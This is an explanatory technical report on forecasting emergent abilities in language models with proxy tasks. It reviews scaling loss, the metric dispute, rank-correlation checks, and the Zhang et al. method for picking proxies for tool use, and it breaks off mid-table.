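# Forecasting Emergent Abilities of Language Models with Proxy Tasks

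## What an emergent ability is and what can be forecast about it

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Most of the training happens in one long stage, called pretraining, over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. A full-size run is expensive, so developers test training recipes (choices such as which data to mix and how to lower the learning rate over time) on cheaper models and keep what works. But if all the cheaper models score zero on a task because none of them has the ability it requires, developers cannot use that task to choose between them.

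One way to forecast an ability that models do not yet show is to use proxy tasks, which are other tasks that small or partly trained models can already do. A researcher uses scores on the proxy tasks to forecast performance on the target task, which measures the missing ability. *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method, and *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reworked it.

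### Abilities that small models lack

The common definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), where an ability is emergent if large models have it and small ones lack it. One example in the paper is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, released in 2020, scored close to zero on this test across several orders of magnitude of training compute. Scores then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs (arithmetic operations used in training), with a model of 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Google's LaMDA models showed the same rise only at 10²³ FLOPs and 68 billion parameters.

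The point of emergence is the amount of training or model size at which the score first rises clearly above chance. It differs about fivefold between the two families, and Wei and colleagues warn against treating it as a fixed property of an ability, since better data can lower it.

Small models' scores on a task can't be extrapolated to predict an emergent ability when they are all near chance. MMLU, for example, is an exam of four-option questions in 57 subjects, so guessing earns 25%. Wei and colleagues report that models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. If a developer has five small models that all score near 25%, those scores are consistent with the ability appearing at twice the size, at a hundred times the size, or never.

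The small differences between the five scores do not help either. On a 1,000-question test, a model that guesses will score within about 1.4 points of 25% two times in three, so the difference between 24.1% and 26.3% may well be due to chance.

People have misread such flat lines. GPT-3 stayed at chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested training a bidirectional model of similar size. PaLM, a later Google model with the same general design, beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

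### Pretraining loss

One quantity does improve smoothly. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and take the negative logarithm; the loss is the average over many tokens. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11% on the correct token, a loss of 2.0 to about 14%. With the amount of training data held fixed, the loss follows a power law in the number of parameters *N*:

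L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

Here L∞ is a lower bound on the loss at any model size, and N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit from small runs. Scaling curves of this kind have held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so researchers can forecast a large model's loss well from a few small models.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) examines whether loss predicts abilities. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same corpus, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on twelve datasets. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of size. On eight datasets, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and grade-school math problems in English and in Chinese), scores stayed at chance until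 the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This definition better accounts for cases like LLaMA-13B, which beats the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute, than one based on size.

The loss still does not solve the forecasting problem. Du and colleagues found the 2.2 threshold by training models past it. Scores at losses above 2.2 did not indicate where the threshold would be, and there is little reason to expect the same threshold with another corpus or tokenizer. The loss also does not show which of two training recipes is better when they use different data. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), cites work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had matching perplexity (the exponential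 of the loss) but performed very differently on emergent tasks once the data distribution shifted.

### The dispute over metrics

Some of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues this with a simple mathematical model. Suppose an answer has five tokens and earns credit only if all five are right. If a language model gets each token right independently with probability *p*, it earns credit with probability *p*⁵.

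| Accuracy per token | All five tokens right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

As per-token accuracy rises in even steps, the number of wrong tokens falls in even steps. A score that requires every token to be correct rises unevenly. For a five-token answer with independent tokens, it gains 14 points as per-token accuracy goes from 50% to 70%, then 42 points from 70% to 90%. Plotted against model size on a logarithmic axis, this looks like an ability appearing suddenly. Tokens are not independent in practice, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the approximation reproduces the published curves fairly well.

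Small tests make the effect stronger. At 10% per token the model earns credit once in 100,000 questions, so it scores exactly zero on a test of normal size. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions for the GPT-3 family, every model scored above chance. When they replaced accuracy with token edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to correct the answer, the curves became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large crowd-sourced suite of tests, appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. They concluded that some reported cases of emergence are products of the analysis, but not that emergence never happens.

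Berti and colleagues are not persuaded by the arithmetic evidence. If a model answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724, the edit distance is one token but the error is 7,000, so a smooth curve in edit distance may show that the answers look closer to correct without showing that the model adds better. They also note that the curves with extra test data use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a climb from under 10% to nearly 100% looks gradual. Both points seem fair, and they weaken the claim that the arithmetic jumps vanish, but the table above still holds for any task with long answers and no partial credit.

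Jumps on multiple-choice tests are harder to explain, because the answer is a single token and errors can't compound. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute them to the cut-off in accuracy, since the model's probability for the correct option rises gradually but the score changes only when that option becomes the most likely one. Du and colleagues tested this on MMLU and C-Eval by replacing accuracy with two smooth metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score (the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth, where lower is better). The jump appeared with both. The probability stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. The Brier score improved earlier, but only toward 0.75, the score for giving every option 25% regardless of the question.

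Gu and colleagues (2025), as described by Berti and colleagues, mixed a small set of synthetic biographies into a large web corpus. As either model size or the share of biographies grew, models went abruptly from learning almost none of the facts to learning them. This jump appeared in validation loss, a continuous measure. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) take a third position, that much of the abruptness comes from chance variation between training runs.

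By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025), also reviewed by Berti and colleagues, fitted curves to leaderboard results for 1,186 models on one set of benchmarks and 4,569 on another, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve benchmarks. This result describes the whole population of models more than any one family. If each family's performance jumps at a different model size, as GPT-3's and LaMDA's did on arithmetic, a curve fitted to thousands of models from many developers will still look gradual.

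The most recent overview, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), concludes that metric choice explains only some reported cases, since researchers also see sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in losses on single examples and in internal representations. It is still unclear which jumps in behavior reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms, but forecasters mostly don't need to know. If a finer metric changes across small models, they can use it to forecast. If it stays flat, as it does on MMLU above a loss of 2.2, they need evidence from another task.

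### Three different forecasts

"Predicting an emergent ability" can mean at least three things, and a method that is good at one may be useless for the others.

A developer choosing between training recipes wants to rank them. For example, the developer might run a low-compute test on each of six data mixtures to predict which will produce the model that is best at using tools at the end of the full run. The forecast can be in arbitrary units because only the order matters. Zhang and colleagues (2026) define their problem as ordering a set of training configurations by their final scores, using only measurements from an earlier point in training.

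Someone deciding whether a planned model will be good enough for a product needs a forecast of its score on the target task, say 70%, give or take five points. Even a perfect ranking of six recipes isn't enough, because the best one could score 75% or 30% with the same ranking.

The third forecast is how much compute, or how large a model, is needed for the ability to appear. This matters most for dangerous abilities. Barez and colleagues note that if an ability can appear after a small increase in scale or training time, tests on intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the finished model. Such forecasts exist, but only for modest increases in scale. Barez and colleagues cite Snell and colleagues (2024), who used small models to predict whether an ability would have emerged in models with up to four times more training compute.

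### Small models and early checkpoints

The measurements that take little compute come from small models and early checkpoints. A small model has few parameters but has finished training. An early checkpoint is a copy of a large model saved during training, with all its parameters but before it has been trained on most of its data.

An early checkpoint of a large model differs from a fully trained small model in more than size. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, which improves the model, and an early checkpoint has not had this benefit. The checkpoint shares the final model's architecture and exact data mixture, but producing it requires the compute for the first part of a large run. A small model takes little compute to train fully, but it may lack the capacity for things that the large one will learn.

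Du and colleagues saved checkpoints of three models (1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters) roughly every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models to completion, each with a learning-rate schedule that ended at its own token count. The relationship between loss and task performance followed the same trend in both sets, though results from intermediate checkpoints of the smaller models scattered more. A known exception is the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's model family. In public results, it did worse in the first tenth of its training than smaller versions with the same loss, and this early period is when a developer would most like to measure performance.

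Researchers can also combine small finished models with partial training runs. Barez and colleagues describe work by Biderman and colleagues that uses both to forecast whether a model will memorize a given training passage. Biderman and colleagues also recommend how to divide a fixed budget between model size and number of tokens.

### Rank correlation and reversed pairs

Researchers check a ranking forecast by comparing the predicted order of the models with the order they later measure. The example below uses invented scores for four models and two forecasts of their ranking.

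| Model | Measured target score | Forecast X | Forecast Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| B | 65 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| C | 63 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| D | 40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Four models make six pairs. Forecast X wrongly ranks C above B but orders the other five pairs correctly. Kendall's rank correlation is the number of correct pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference between each model's forecast position and its true position. The squared differences add up to 1 + 1 = 2, which gives 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8. Both measures range from 1 for an identical order to −1 for a fully reversed one, and zero means no relation.

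Forecast Y also has one reversed pair, A and B, so it gets the same 0.67 and 0.8. But Y is the worse forecast to act on, because a developer who follows it trains model B, which scores seven points below A, the best model and the one X ranks first. Neither coefficient depends on where in the ranking the mistake falls.

A high rank correlation over four or five models is also weak evidence that a forecasting method works. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders. One matches the measured order exactly and three differ from it by a single reversed pair, so a random ordering scores 0.67 or higher on Kendall's tau one time in six. The measured scores have to be clearly distinguishable from chance, because if all the models are guessing, their "true" order is noise.

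### Tool use as the running case

Tool use is the ability that recurs throughout this report. A model uses a tool by writing a request in a fixed format, such as a call to a weather service with the name of a city. A program runs the request, and the model continues with the result. The Zhang et al. papers use this ability as their test case because it draws on several simpler skills at once.

*T-Eval* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) scores six parts of tool use separately: instruction following, planning, reasoning, retrieval, understanding and review. It has 23,305 test cases, with an average of 5.8 calling steps per query, according to *Enhancing LLM Tool Use with High-quality Instruction Data from Knowledge Graph* (2025). The separate scores matter because of the dispute over metrics. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a six-step chain only 53% of the time, so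 a benchmark that marked only the final outcome would show a much steeper rise in scores than one that marks each part.

A base model, meaning one straight out of pretraining, is a poor subject for such a test. It has learned to continue text and has had no particular training in reading a list of available tools and replying with a well-formed call, so a score of zero may mean only that the answer was in the wrong format. Zhao and colleagues saw this problem on MMLU after re-initializing part of a small model and training it further. Some copies scored near 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not produce valid multiple-choice answers.

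The remedy is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on examples of the desired behavior. In the 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each pretrained model for five passes over a dataset of function calls before running T-Eval. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. The score reflects both pretraining and fine-tuning, so a fair comparison of pretraining recipes has to use the same fine-tuning for every model.

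Answer format can change a model's score sharply. In *ToLeaP* (2025), a study of tool learning across many models, the chat version of Llama-2-7B scores 68.7 on the instruction-following part of T-Eval when it may answer as a plain string, but 0.25 when it must answer in JSON, a strict structured format. The same table shows how much small models have improved. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters, scores 89.0 on retrieval in string form and 54.1 on planning. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had listed instruction tuning as emergent, citing a case where it hurt models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones.

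Tool use is already routine in current frontier models, so developers are no longer waiting to see whether it will appear. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats it as part of what such systems ordinarily do. Tool use is still emergent within a training run, because a new model starts with no meaningful score on T-Eval and gains one later. A developer with several candidate recipes would like to know early which will produce the largest gain.

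## Choosing proxy tasks by correlation across models

To forecast T-Eval scores from early measurements, a developer must first choose which other tasks to measure. In December 2024, Zhang and colleagues proposed a way to choose them from existing data. They took fully trained models that varied in their ability to use tools, looked up the models' scores on many ordinary benchmarks, and ranked the benchmarks by how strongly their scores correlated with T-Eval scores across models. They call this correlation between a candidate task and the target task the relevance score. The version they published at AAAI in 2026 keeps this procedure but renames the score "alignment". A separate robustness score then removes candidates whose scores vary mostly by chance.

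### The table of models and tasks

The pool has 42 candidate tasks in five groups: reasoning (16), comprehension (9), problem-solving (7), language (6) and knowledge (4). They include MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school math problems), HumanEval (writing short Python functions) and CHID (filling in Chinese idioms). Zhang and colleagues chose public benchmarks because leaderboards already hold scores for many models, so filling the table with scores takes little new computation. Most of the tasks are also four-option questions, so a half-trained model can at least give an answer.

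Zhang and colleagues used 17 pairs of models, each a base model and a chat model tuned from it. The models range from 7 to 72 billion parameters and include versions of Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek, InternLM2 and Baichuan2. The list pairs Baichuan2-13B-Chat with a 7-billion-parameter base model, which is probably a misprint. Scores for both models in each pair on the 42 candidates came from the public OpenCompass leaderboard. The researchers ran T-Eval themselves, only on the chat models, because it is poorly suited to base models.

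These scores form a matrix with one row per model and one column per task. The proxies are the tasks whose columns are most similar to the T-Eval column.

### Normalizing by task and by model

Raw scores are awkward to compare, because 40% may be excellent on one benchmark and poor on another. Zhang and colleagues therefore normalize the matrix in two steps. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the score of model *i* on task *j*. The first step works down each column:

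zᵢⱼ = (sᵢⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of task *j*'s scores across all models. The second step works along each row:

pᵢⱼ = (zᵢⱼ − mᵢ) / dᵢ

where *m*ᵢ and *d*ᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of model *i*'s *z* values across all tasks. The relevance score of a candidate is the correlation between its column of *p* values and the target's.

Normalizing by task alone doesn't change the correlations, because it shifts and rescales all of a task's scores in the same way, which doesn't affect Pearson's, Spearman's or Kendall's coefficients. Normalizing by model changes them, as an invented example with four models and four tasks shows.

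| Model | Tool use (target) | Math | Reading | Idioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 88 | 62 |
| B | 70 | 30 | 92 | 68 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 84 | 50 |
| D | 50 | 10 | 80 | 56 |

All three candidates look like good proxies here. Their Pearson correlations with tool use are 0.80 for math, 0.80 for reading and 0.60 for idioms. After both steps the table becomes:

| Model | Tool use (target) | Math | Reading | Idioms |
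|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| B | −0.30 | −1.51 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.00 | 1.41 | 0.00 | −1.41 |
| D | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.73 |

The correlations with tool use are now 0.63 for math, −0.54 for reading and −0.73 for idioms. Math and reading were tied before this step, but now only math correlates positively. The step removes each model's overall level and keeps its relative strengths and weaknesses. Model A was good at everything, so its row now shows only that it was better at tool use and math than at the other two tasks. Model D came last on three tasks and next to last on idioms, so its idioms score becomes a large positive number. A candidate scores high if the models that are unusually good at it, relative to their overall level, are also unusually good at tool use in the same sense.

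The step also lowers correlations. Every row now adds up to zero, so if some columns rise together, others have to fall. This pulls the average correlation between columns to around −0.3 with four columns, but only slightly below zero with about 40. The 2026 paper's relevance scores run from −0.5 to +0.7, roughly as expected after such a step. A score of −0.5 means that the task makes up a smaller share of better tool users' strengths, but they aren't necessarily worse at it.

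Both papers define the two steps only for the candidate tasks. The 2026 paper calls the target column "normalized" but doesn't explain how. The example assumes that T-Eval goes through both steps. If T-Eval kept its overall level, the relevance score would compare one task's profile with another task's level, which is harder to interpret.

### Which correlation coefficient to use

Pearson's coefficient measures how close two columns come to a straight-line relation, while Spearman's and Kendall's compare their rank order. The ranking of the 42 candidate tasks can change with the choice of coefficient or the set of models. Zhang and colleagues chose the coefficient whose ranking changed least when they changed the models.

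They first ranked the candidates using all the models. Then they drew a random sample of 6, 8 or 10 models, recomputed the ranking, and counted how many of the new top ten were also in the original top ten. They repeated the draw 15, 25 or 35 times and averaged the counts. In the table, the number before the slash is the average overlap with the original top ten, and the number after it is the average overlap between the top tens of two samples.

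| Models per sample | Rounds of sampling | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25 | 0.444 / 0.359 | 0.444 / 0.325 | 0.492 / 0.372 |
| 8 | 25 | 0.544 / 0.418 | 0.516 / 0.392 | 0.548 / 0.431 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.560 / 0.467 | 0.613 / 0.491 | 0.640 / 0.522 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.500 / 0.476 | 0.568 / 0.472 | 0.580 / 0.475 |
| 10 | 35 | 0.551 / 0.435 | 0.574 / 0.434 | 0.574 / 0.457 |

Kendall's coefficient was best or tied for best in almost every comparison, and Zhang and colleagues adopted it, but its lead is small. Its overlap with the full-set list falls from 0.640 with 15 rounds to 0.574 with 35. The number of rounds should not affect the expected overlap, since more rounds only average over more draws, so this difference of 0.066 is sampling noise. It is larger than Kendall's lead over Spearman in any row. With 35 rounds, the most reliable setting, the two coefficients tie on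 overlap with the full-set list.

The overlap is low for every coefficient, and this matters more than which one is chosen. The lists of ten tasks from two samples of models overlap by 0.33 to 0.52, so they share about three to five tasks. Two lists of ten picked at random from 42 tasks would share 10 × 10 / 42 ≈ 2.4 tasks on average, an overlap of 0.24, so the lists agree more than chance but are far from stable.

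Even these figures somewhat overstate the agreement. Each sample is part of the full set, which makes its list more likely to match the full-set list. Two samples of ten also share about six models with each other if the draws come from 17 models. A developer who built the table from 17 completely different models would probably get a list that agreed less.

The 2026 paper reprints these numbers but misreads them. Its method section defines *S* as the number of random model subsets, which matches the number of rounds in the 2024 paper. In the results section, Zhang and colleagues instead treat *S* as the number of proxy tasks, and conclude that small, well-chosen sets of 15 tasks often do better than sets of 35 because too much diversity adds noise. The table doesn't vary the number of proxy tasks, so it can't show how many to use. The drop from *S* = 15 to *S* = 35 is the same noise between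 batches of random draws.

### The tasks that ranked highest

In the 2024 paper, the top ten under both Kendall and Spearman contained five reasoning, four problem-solving and one language task. Pearson's top ten had five reasoning, three problem-solving and two comprehension tasks. The 2026 paper names these tasks. The reasoning tasks near the top are HumanEval, MBPP (also short Python programs), GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) and BBH (a hard subset of BIG-Bench). The problem-solving tasks, mostly exams, are CMMLU (a Chinese counterpart of MMLU), AGIEval and GAOKAO-Bench (both built from entrance exams) and ARC-c (school science questions). C3 (Chinese reading comprehension) and XSum (news summaries) also appear in the upper ranks. The bottom five include CSL (Chinese scientific abstracts), WSC (working out what a pronoun refers to) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage).

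Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning and problem-solving best predict tool use, which they find natural because tool use takes several steps. This seems plausible for the individual tasks, but the count by category is weaker evidence than it looks. Reasoning tasks make up 16 of the 42 candidates, so a random ten would include about four of them on average, and five or more about 30% of the time. Four problem-solving tasks out of a possible seven is more surprising, since a random ten would include at least four only about 4% of the time.

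Luck also affects the individual scores. If all 42 tasks were unrelated to tool use, the highest of their Pearson correlations across 17 models would still be around 0.5. A score of 0.7 is clearly above that, but a developer can learn very little from a score of 0.4 in the middle of the list.

The tasks at the top of the list, such as HumanEval and GSM8K, also make poor proxies because small and early models score close to zero on them, just as they do on tool use. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, GSM8K-style math stayed at chance above a loss of 2.2. Early models are likely to fail at the tasks most like the target for the same reasons they fail at the target. Zhang and colleagues therefore passed over HumanEval, GSM8K and similar tasks and kept six on which early models gave stable scores: C3, CMNLI, OCNLI, CHID, RTE and CMMLU. All six are multiple-choice, so a researcher can score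 a model by checking which option it gives the highest probability, without having it write an answer.

The 2026 paper names only two of these six, CMMLU and C3, among the high-ranking tasks. CMNLI, OCNLI and RTE test whether one sentence follows from another, and Zhang and colleagues count all three as reasoning tasks. If the five reasoning tasks in the top ten are the five that the paper names, these three are not in the top ten. The final set is therefore a compromise between relevance and measurability, and the relevance scores of the best-ranked tasks do not apply to it.

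Five of the six (all but RTE) are also in Chinese, although Chinese tasks make up only about a quarter of the pool. Ten of the 17 chat models come from Chinese developers, and the other seven are Llama, Vicuna or Mistral models. After normalization removes each model's overall level, skill in Chinese relative to English may be one of the largest remaining differences between models. If the Chinese developers' models were also better at tool use for their size, perhaps because they were newer, Chinese tasks would get high relevance scores without sharing any skill with tool use. Zhang and colleagues report no check that separates this explanation from a shared skill. Rerunning the selection on the Chinese and non-Chinese models separately would help, though seven models is a very small sample.

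The ranking scores each task separately, so it can also pick several tasks that measure nearly the same thing. For example, HumanEval and MBPP both test writing short Python functions, and GSM8K and MATH both test math. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) looked for small sets of BIG-Bench tasks that would predict a new model family's scores on all the others. Sets chosen for diversity, by grouping similar tasks and taking one from the middle of each group, did as well as or better than the best of 5,000 random sets. The 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard did no better than random sets of 16.

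The choice of tasks can reverse a comparison. Ye and colleagues used scores on BIG-Bench Hard to predict how a 2-billion-parameter Google model and GPT-3 Large would do on the full suite. They predicted that the Google model would win on 20% of tasks and GPT-3 Large on 10%, with the rest tied. In the actual results, GPT-3 Large won on 30% and the Google model on 14%. They were trying to recover a whole suite of scores rather than predict one target, so diversity may matter less for tool use. Still, the result suggests that ten tasks with high relevance scores can provide much less information than ten independent measurements.

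### General ability as a rival explanation

A benchmark might track T-Eval simply because better models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gathered scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Eight benchmarks had enough scores in common to compare, and all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, averaging 0.82. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier analysis of 29 models, in which the average correlation between tasks was lower, at 0.56.

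GSM8K and T-Eval may correlate only because both measure how good a model is overall. Krakauer points out that models are not independent samples, because developers release them in sequence and design each to improve on the last. Later models tend to be better at everything, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate in a collection that spans several years. Differences in model size also make benchmarks correlate. In the analysis of 29 models, the factor that explained the most variation had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count.

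This matters for how Zhang and colleagues use the scores. Their 17 models differ about tenfold in size, but a developer choosing between six data mixtures usually trains all six models at the same size, in the same month, with the same architecture. That removes the differences that produced most of the correlation, so the proxy would still be useful only if it shared a skill with the target task.

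Normalizing by model is a partial defense, since it takes out each model's overall level. How much it takes out depends on whether general ability affects all tasks equally. Suppose that the score of model *i* on task *j*, after normalizing by task, is

zᵢⱼ = λⱼ gᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where *g*ᵢ is the model's general ability, λⱼ is how strongly task *j* depends on it, and *e*ᵢⱼ is everything else. Averaging over many tasks gives roughly λ̄ *g*ᵢ, where λ̄ is the average of the λⱼ. Subtracting that average leaves

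(λⱼ − λ̄) gᵢ + eᵢⱼ

If all tasks depend equally on general ability, normalizing by model cancels it out, and the relevance score reflects only the specific skills in *e*. If tool use and GSM8K both depend on general ability more than the average task does, some of it remains in both columns, and they correlate without sharing any specific skill. With λ = 0.95 for both tasks and an average λ of 0.75, normalizing would lower their correlation from 0.90 to about 0.3. Normalizing therefore removes most of the effect of general ability, but what remains can still produce a modest positive relevance score.

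In Krakauer's data, five common benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions) depend on the main component almost equally. Such similar λ values would make the subtraction work well. But the pool of 42 tasks is much more mixed, and includes pronoun puzzles, translation, and predicting the last word of a passage, which probably depend on general ability less than hard exams do.

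The general factor may also be weaker among recent models. On four benchmarks, Krakauer's main component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but 64% among those from September 2024 on, when reasoning models appeared. The later group has only four models, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Among recent models, overall ability can reveal little about performance on agent tasks. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models whose base versions all scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU. After further training for chat and agent use, they differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects. Scores on math and short coding tasks also correlated only weakly with SWE-bench Verified scores. Part of the reason is that a benchmark can't separate models that all score about the same on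 it.

*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin et al., 2026) found an even wider spread. For ten open base models, it computed Spearman's correlation between the base model's benchmark score and the SWE-bench Verified score of the finished model built from it. The correlation was 0.830 for RepoBench XFirst, which tests code completion using other files in the same project. It was 0.091 for MBPP and −0.394 for HumanEval, two of the tasks that ranked highest for T-Eval. With ten models, −0.394 is not clearly different from zero, but it is clearly not a strong positive correlation. The two findings are compatible because the target, models and normalization differ, but they suggest that developers should recompute relevance scores for each new target and each new generation of models.

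A better test of a selection method is to leave out a model, choose the proxies using the others, and then forecast the missing model's score. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) did this in *PACE* with 14 models and four agent benchmarks. They selected individual questions instead of whole tasks from 19 ordinary benchmarks, partly by the strength of each question's rank correlation with the target. With 100 questions, the forecasts had an average Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the measured scores and an average error of 3.8 points. For SWE-bench Verified the correlation was 0.67, up from 0.39 before they added a step that resamples the target benchmark's questions to allow for noise in the models' target scores.

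The questions Song and colleagues select are sometimes hard to explain by shared skills. SWE-bench Verified involves only text, yet 65 of the 100 questions selected for it test image understanding. Song and colleagues suggest that these questions separate frontier models most sharply, while most of the models already do well on plain coding questions. That explanation is more consistent with the questions measuring general ability than any specific coding skill.

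Some of the high correlations may also be due to chance. The pool has nearly 60,000 questions, and only 13 models are available when one is left out. If every model answered every question by coin flip, about 175 questions would still split the 13 models perfectly into a better and a worse group. Real answers are not coin flips, and the forecasts for left-out models are well above chance, but with so few models, a high correlation is weak evidence that a question and the target draw on the same ability. Song and colleagues warn that the error may grow for a model that differs in architecture or training from the 14, and recommend updating that set of models regularly.

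### An ability that no model has yet

All of these methods need target scores that differ between models. Zhang and colleagues had such scores for T-Eval because 17 chat models could already use tools, some much better than others. If every model scored zero, the standard deviation σ of the target scores would be zero, and the first normalization would divide by zero. If every model were guessing, the tasks that happened to match the noise would get the highest relevance scores.

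The selection step can find proxies only for abilities that some models already have. This is narrower than Berti and colleagues' description of proxy tasks as an empirical basis for learning which skills will emerge at larger scales. Tool use was emergent within the developer's own training run, but other people's models already had it, and the proxies were identified from those models' scores. The step cannot identify proxies for an ability that no model has shown, including the dangerous abilities for which an early warning would matter most.

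One way around this is to choose proxies using a related ability that some models do have, and hope that the same proxies work for both. Ye and colleagues' main experiment gives some idea of how much related tasks can help. They collected 56,143 results from BIG-Bench, covering 51 models in six families and 313 tasks. They trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model family, the number of parameters, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. On results held out at random, it explained more than 95% of the variance. It explained 94% for tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent and 95% for the rest.

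Emergence looks nearly as predictable as anything else in this test partly because random holdout makes the problem easy. If the training data include a model's score on a task with one worked example and with three, predicting the score with two is mostly interpolation. One of the five most predictable tasks was a set of modified arithmetic problems known for its sudden jumps in performance. Ye and colleagues think the network could predict the jump because its training data already contained it, for other models or with other numbers of examples. Predictions were also more accurate when the data included a closely related task, such as another part of the same BIG-Bench task, or a closely related model family.

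The share of variance explained fell to 86% in a harder test, where Ye and colleagues held out whole model families on whole sets of tasks. This matches the situation of a developer with a new model and a partial set of scores. At least in the worst-fitting cases they examined, the errors were often false alarms, in which the network forecast an emergent ability that did not appear. For a developer choosing a recipe, a false alarm wastes some compute. In a safety assessment, it is probably better than missing an ability, provided false alarms are not so frequent that people stop paying attention.

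Ye and colleagues also left out the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM and tried to predict their results from smaller models. Their network predicted results on prompts with three worked examples well from results on prompts with up to two, explaining more than 90% of the variance, but extrapolating to a larger model remained difficult. Accuracy improved considerably when they gave the network a tenth of the large model's own results. Someone forecasting the first model to have an ability won't have such results, because that model does not exist yet.

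## Testing proxy tasks on small models

A high relevance score shows that finished models which do well on a candidate task also tend to use tools well, but a small or half-trained model's score on that task may still be uninformative. Two copies of a small model, trained on the same text in a different order, can end up two or three points apart on a benchmark. If two data mixtures also give models two or three points apart, a developer can't tell whether the difference comes from the data or from chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore run a second test on the candidates, in which they train small models and check that a change of data moves the score more than chance does.

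### The robustness score

The test needs two small-model ensembles, which are sets of models trained from scratch that differ in one controlled respect. In one set, each model trains on a different data source. In the other, all the models train on the same data and differ only by chance. For each task, the variance of the scores within a set is

V = Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̄)² / (k − 1)

where *x*ⱼ is the score of model *j*, x̄ is the mean score in the set and *k* is the number of models. The robustness score (the 2026 paper calls it "consistency") is the ratio of the two variances:

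R = V(data) / V(chance)

If chance variation is equally large in both sets, V(data) is that variation plus whatever the choice of data adds. R should then be about 1 for a task on which the data makes no difference. An R of 10 would mean that the data source accounts for nine-tenths of the variation among models trained on different data.

Zhang and colleagues trained eight models with the architecture of Qwen-1.8B, a 1.8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They trained models A, B and C on 30 billion tokens each from RefinedWeb, a filtered collection of English web pages. According to the method section, such models start from different random parameters, but the researchers mention only that they shuffled the text differently for each model when they describe the experiment. They trained models D to H on 100 billion tokens each from RefinedWeb, RedPajama V2 (also web pages), Wikipedia,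 BooksCorpus and CodeParrot (computer code).

The researchers scored all eight models on the six tasks they kept from the relevance step: C3 (reading comprehension), CMNLI, OCNLI and RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), CHID (idioms) and CMMLU (exam questions).

| Model | Training tokens | C3 | CHID | CMMLU | RTE | CMNLI | OCNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
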